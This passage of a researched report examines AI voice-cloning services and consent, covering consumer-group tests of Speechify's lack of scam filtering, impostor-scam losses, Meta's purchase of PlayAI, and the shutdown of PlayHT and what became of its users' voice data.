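The testers then tried scripts based on known scams: a parcel held over an unpaid fee of $1.45, a boss asking for five $100 gift cards, and a frightened grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. Speechify read them all without a warning. The testers also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of the New Hampshire robocall. These results are good evidence that Speechify had no effective scam filter and did not block at least one very famous voice. Speechify had itself promoted a "Barack Obama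 voice simulator", for which the federation found no sign of a licence.

In another test, a voice cloned in the paid Studio also worked in Speechify's free product. The federation argues that this undermines a safeguard, but this is weaker evidence because a paywall is usually just a way to charge people. The federation itself describes Speechify's limit on free downloads as "a monetization tool".

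The federation alleges violations of Section 5, of state consumer laws, and of laws on digital impersonation in Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Washington. It expects Speechify to invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. It argues that Speechify is not just hosting someone else's words, because the company's own software generates the speech. The federation also argues that the Consumer Reports study put Speechify on notice that self-attestation was inadequate, which would make later misuse easier to foresee. Speechify does not appear to have responded publicly to these claims.

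### The other services and the scale of the fraud

Hassan had written to Speechify, ElevenLabs, Lovo and Veed three months earlier. She asked ElevenLabs whether it required a live recording or a unique script, how many non-consensual clones it had caught before and after they were created, and how often its block on public figures worked. The answers would show how well the safeguards work on real users, which a test with one employee's voice cannot. None of the four companies appears to have published a reply. The requirements at ElevenLabs, Lovo, Descript and Resemble AI may have changed since Consumer Reports tested them.

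Americans told the Federal Trade Commission that they lost $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to the Consumer Federation of America. One in three reports to the Commission that year was about an impostor scam. These totals include scams carried out by text message, by email and by callers using their own voices, so they don't measure how much of the increase came from voice cloning.

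The FBI put losses to AI-related scams at $893 million in 2025, a figure cited in the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation by Scammers* (2026). It covers all AI-related scams, with no separate figure for cloned voices, and may miss cases in which the victim never realised AI was involved.

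## Meta's purchase and the closing of the service

On 26 June 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta was in advanced talks to buy PlayAI. Its unnamed sources expected Meta to take the start-up's technology and "some of its employees", but warned that the deal could still change (Bloomberg Law, *Meta in Talks to Buy AI Voice Startup PlayAI*, 2025). Meta declined to comment. PlayAI's public channels went quiet around the same time (AIwire, 2025).

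About two weeks later, a Meta spokesperson confirmed the acquisition to Bloomberg but would say nothing more. According to an internal memo reviewed by Bloomberg for *Meta acquires voice AI startup PlayAI, continuing to add talent* (2025), the "entire PlayAI team" would join Meta the following week and report to Johan Schalkwyk, who had recently arrived from Sesame AI, another voice start-up. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices*, reports that Schalkwyk had previously worked on speech at Google and that the PlayAI team had about 35 people.

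The "entire" team was to join Meta, whereas the June sources had mentioned only "some" of it. The plan may have changed during the talks, or the June sources may have known only part of it. PlayAI had 40 employees in November 2024, so a few people had probably left before the sale.

Neither company disclosed the price. The $21 million that PlayAI had announced the previous November is a poor guide to it, because large technology companies were then paying much more than usual for start-ups whose staff they wanted.

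### What Meta wanted

The memo described PlayAI's natural voices and its "platform for easy voice creation" as a great match for Meta's work on AI Characters, Meta AI, wearables and audio content creation.

Meta AI is the company's assistant, and the wearables are mainly smart glasses, which have no keyboard and so depend on speech. Both could work with only a small set of voices from paid performers. Meta had already licensed the voices of Judi Dench, John Cena and three other celebrities in September 2024, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit that seven Illinois journalists and narrators brought over Meta's voice models.

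A tool for making new voices would be more useful for AI Characters, which are chatbot personas, and for audio content. The quoted part of the memo doesn't specify whether "voice creation" meant designing voices that belong to nobody or cloning real people's voices, and only cloning would raise PlayHT's consent problem.

Meta was hiring heavily in AI that summer. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then took charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to The Decoder's *Meta acquires audio AI startup WaveForms*, in August Meta reportedly bought a second voice start-up, WaveForms, which worked on recognising and mimicking emotion in speech. Its co-founder Alexis Conneau had worked on voice conversation at OpenAI. WaveForms had raised $40 million at a valuation of $200 million the previous December, and SiliconANGLE's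 *Meta reportedly acquires voice AI startup WaveForms* (2025) inferred a sale price in the hundreds of millions. No similar valuation is public for PlayAI.

Within a month, Meta had acquired two small teams that worked on expressive speech. Biometric Update's *Meta acquires voice generator startup PlayAI* suggested that Meta might be less interested in deploying PlayAI than in "simply consuming it". Closing PlayAI's service fits that reading, though Meta may also have planned to use the technology in its own products.

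### How the service closed

PlayAI's closing announcement no longer seems to be online. Gaga AI's *PlayHT Review and Alternatives* summarises it as saying that the company would retire the studio, API and voice agents on 31 December 2025. It accepted no new sign-ups, and existing subscribers kept their access until that date. Gaga AI was marketing its own product to PlayHT's customers, but several other companies give the same date for the final closing.

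Developers lost access months earlier, judging by notices from two businesses that had built PlayHT's voices into their products. Kore.ai, which sells software for contact centres, told customers in *Important Update* that PlayHT had "officially deprecated" its voice API and that they had to switch to another provider by 15 July 2025 or risk silence on their phone lines. That deadline fell three days after Bloomberg reported the sale, so PlayHT had probably warned some business customers before the sale was public. Coyle (2025) wrote in *30th July 2025*, a notice to customers of the audio company AudioStack, that the PlayHT voices "no longer work" and that AudioStack had removed them from its library.

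Competitors give more exact dates, but there is less reason to trust them. Fliki's *Best PlayHT Alternative After Meta Acquisition* says the API shut down on 26 July, "weeks ahead of schedule". Ramesh (2026), in *Affected by Play AI / Play HT's acquisition by Meta?*, written for the voice company Murf AI, also describes an early cut-off and cites Reddit users. Both accounts fit AudioStack's notice. ElevenLabs' *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026* says the API ended on 31 December. AudioStack's account is stronger because it wrote at the time and had lost the voices itself. ElevenLabs may have confused the API with the rest of the platform, or some customers may have kept access longer.

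Customers had little contractual protection. In its *Terms of Service* (2023), PlayHT reserved the right to discontinue any part of the service, including paid features, without notice or liability. It also ruled out refunds except within 24 hours of a payment or where the law required them. It is not publicly known whether PlayHT was more generous in practice.

### Recordings and cloned voices

Customers could not transfer their cloned voices to another service because the clones were stored on PlayHT's servers. PlayHT's terms advised customers to keep copies of everything they uploaded. Anyone who had kept copies could make a new clone at another company within minutes.

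Customers without the original recording had only the speech PlayHT had already generated. Gibbs (2026), in *Migrate from PlayHT to Inworld Realtime TTS After Shutdown*, advises against cloning from such audio because cloning a clone compounds its flaws. This could matter a good deal to a family that had cloned a dead relative's voice and lost the original recording.

Gibbs, who runs the competing voice company Inworld AI, also writes that PlayHT deleted its users' voice data on 31 December 2025. He cites no notice from PlayHT, and he had a commercial reason to tell customers that their clones were permanently gone. ElevenLabs writes only that users lost access to their clones, which could happen even if PlayHT kept the files. Neither PlayAI nor Meta appears to have publicly confirmed the deletion.

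If the recordings survived, Meta may have them. PlayHT promised in its 2023 terms not to train its models on content that customers submitted. That promise would presumably bind Meta if it took over the customer contracts, but the structure of the deal is not public, and PlayHT may have changed its terms by 2025. The clauses on ending the service cover customers' access but do not commit PlayHT to deleting anything. PlayHT also reserved the right to use de-identified data for internal purposes, though it is hard to see how anyone could de-identify a recognisable voice.

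All these promises were to customers, not to people whose voices had been cloned without their knowledge. Those people would benefit most from deletion but are the least able to find out whether it happened.

Deletion could also destroy evidence. Clips made before the closing can still circulate, and an investigator who traced one to PlayAI would need the account records to identify who made it. Meta has not said whether it kept those records or the means Syed had mentioned of recognising PlayAI's audio. It is also unclear whether PlayAI's agreement to supply Reality Defender with voice models continued after the sale.

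### The models on Groq

PlayAI's speech models remained available for longer on Groq's chips. Groq emailed users on 23 December 2025 to say that the English and Arabic versions would shut down on 31 December, according to Groq's *Model Deprecation*. Users had eight days' notice, whereas the other dated notices that Groq sent between May 2025 and June 2026 gave them at least 17 days, and in one case three months.

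Groq explained the change by describing the replacement, Canopy Labs' Orpheus family of models, as faster and more expressive. It did not mention Meta, but the sale was probably at least part of the reason, because the shutdown fell on the day PlayAI's own service was due to close and the notice was unusually short.

On 30 January 2026, Groq announced in its *Changelog* that its chat application had moved to Orpheus. It also urged developers still using the PlayAI models to switch before the shutdown date, which had passed a month earlier. The models may still have been available, or Groq may have reused old wording.

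Other companies had built on Groq. One of them, SignalWire, which sells communications software to developers, had offered an engine called "playai-turbo". It renamed the engine "groq-tts" and connected it to Orpheus, so its customers got another company's voices.

Hosting a PlayAI model on another company's chips did not keep it available after PlayAI closed. A company that never releases its cloning model for download can withdraw it from public use far more completely than the developer of an open model, who cannot recall the copies people already have.

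### What the sale changed for consent

The closing stopped all new non-consensual cloning on PlayHT, which no consent check could have done, but it also stopped cloning with the speaker's consent. It probably had little effect on non-consensual cloning in general, because PlayHT's competitors wanted to take over its users. Murf AI offered them six months free, including voice replication.

Judging by Gibbs's guide for developers, the move was easy. His sample request for a new clone at Inworld contains a name for the voice, a language and a recording, which he recommends keeping to 5 to 15 seconds. PlayHT's API had required almost the same information. The Inworld request has no field for the speaker's consent, though Inworld may ask for a declaration elsewhere. One account could hold 1,000 cloned voices.

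PlayAI's team joined a company with far more users. PlayAI counted almost 40,000 customers in late 2024, while Loevy & Loevy put the daily users of Meta's apps at about 3.58 billion. If Meta offered all of them voice cloning with only PlayHT's tick box as the consent check, many more people could clone voices without consent, using the many videos already on Facebook and Instagram.

Meta's past conduct gives some reason to expect more caution. In 2023 it announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from two seconds of audio, but withheld the model because of the potential for misuse. Loevy & Loevy cite this to argue that Meta is careful when it chooses to be. They allege that Meta trained Voicebox and other models on people's voices without asking them, while paying celebrities for theirs.

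Meta does not appear to have published consent rules for a cloning tool based on PlayAI's work. Its most similar feature translates the speech in Reels, Meta's short videos, and dubs it in an imitation of the original voice. Most creators who use it are presumably translating themselves, so consent is less of a problem than it was at PlayHT, although a video can contain somebody else's voice. According to the complaint, Meta does not offer the feature in Illinois or Texas, whose biometric privacy laws cover voiceprints. If those laws are the reason, as the plaintiffs claim, they have restricted a voice product more effectively than the federal rules on unfair practices restricted PlayHT.

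### Meta's voice products since the purchase

No public document appears to link a particular Meta product to the PlayAI team. *Meta's new AI transcription model can distinguish between multiple speakers and languages* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta Superintelligence Labs released a model in September 2026 that transcribes speech and tells several speakers apart. PlayAI specialised in a different task, turning text into speech.

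The voice feature that Meta announced in November 2026 is closer to what the memo described. Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) introduced speech and expressive avatars in the Muse app. Hutchinson's *Meta makes Muse agents speak* (2026) reports that the AI tool replies in a voice the user selects. PlayAI's engineers may well have worked on the feature, but it is equally plausible that WaveForms' staff or Meta's existing speech researchers did. Selecting a ready-made voice raises none of the questions that uploading a recording to PlayHT did.

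Loevy & Loevy allege in their complaint that part of PlayAI's business continued, with Meta selling voice-agent services to companies in Illinois since the purchase. The lawyers include this allegation to show that an Illinois court can hear the case, and they name no product or customer. Their main claims concern Voicebox and three other models that Meta announced in 2023, two years before it bought PlayAI. The voice-agent allegation is also hard to reconcile with Gaga AI's report that PlayAI retired its voice agents along with everything else. Meta may have built a new service for businesses, or the lawyers may have assumed that it kept the old one running.
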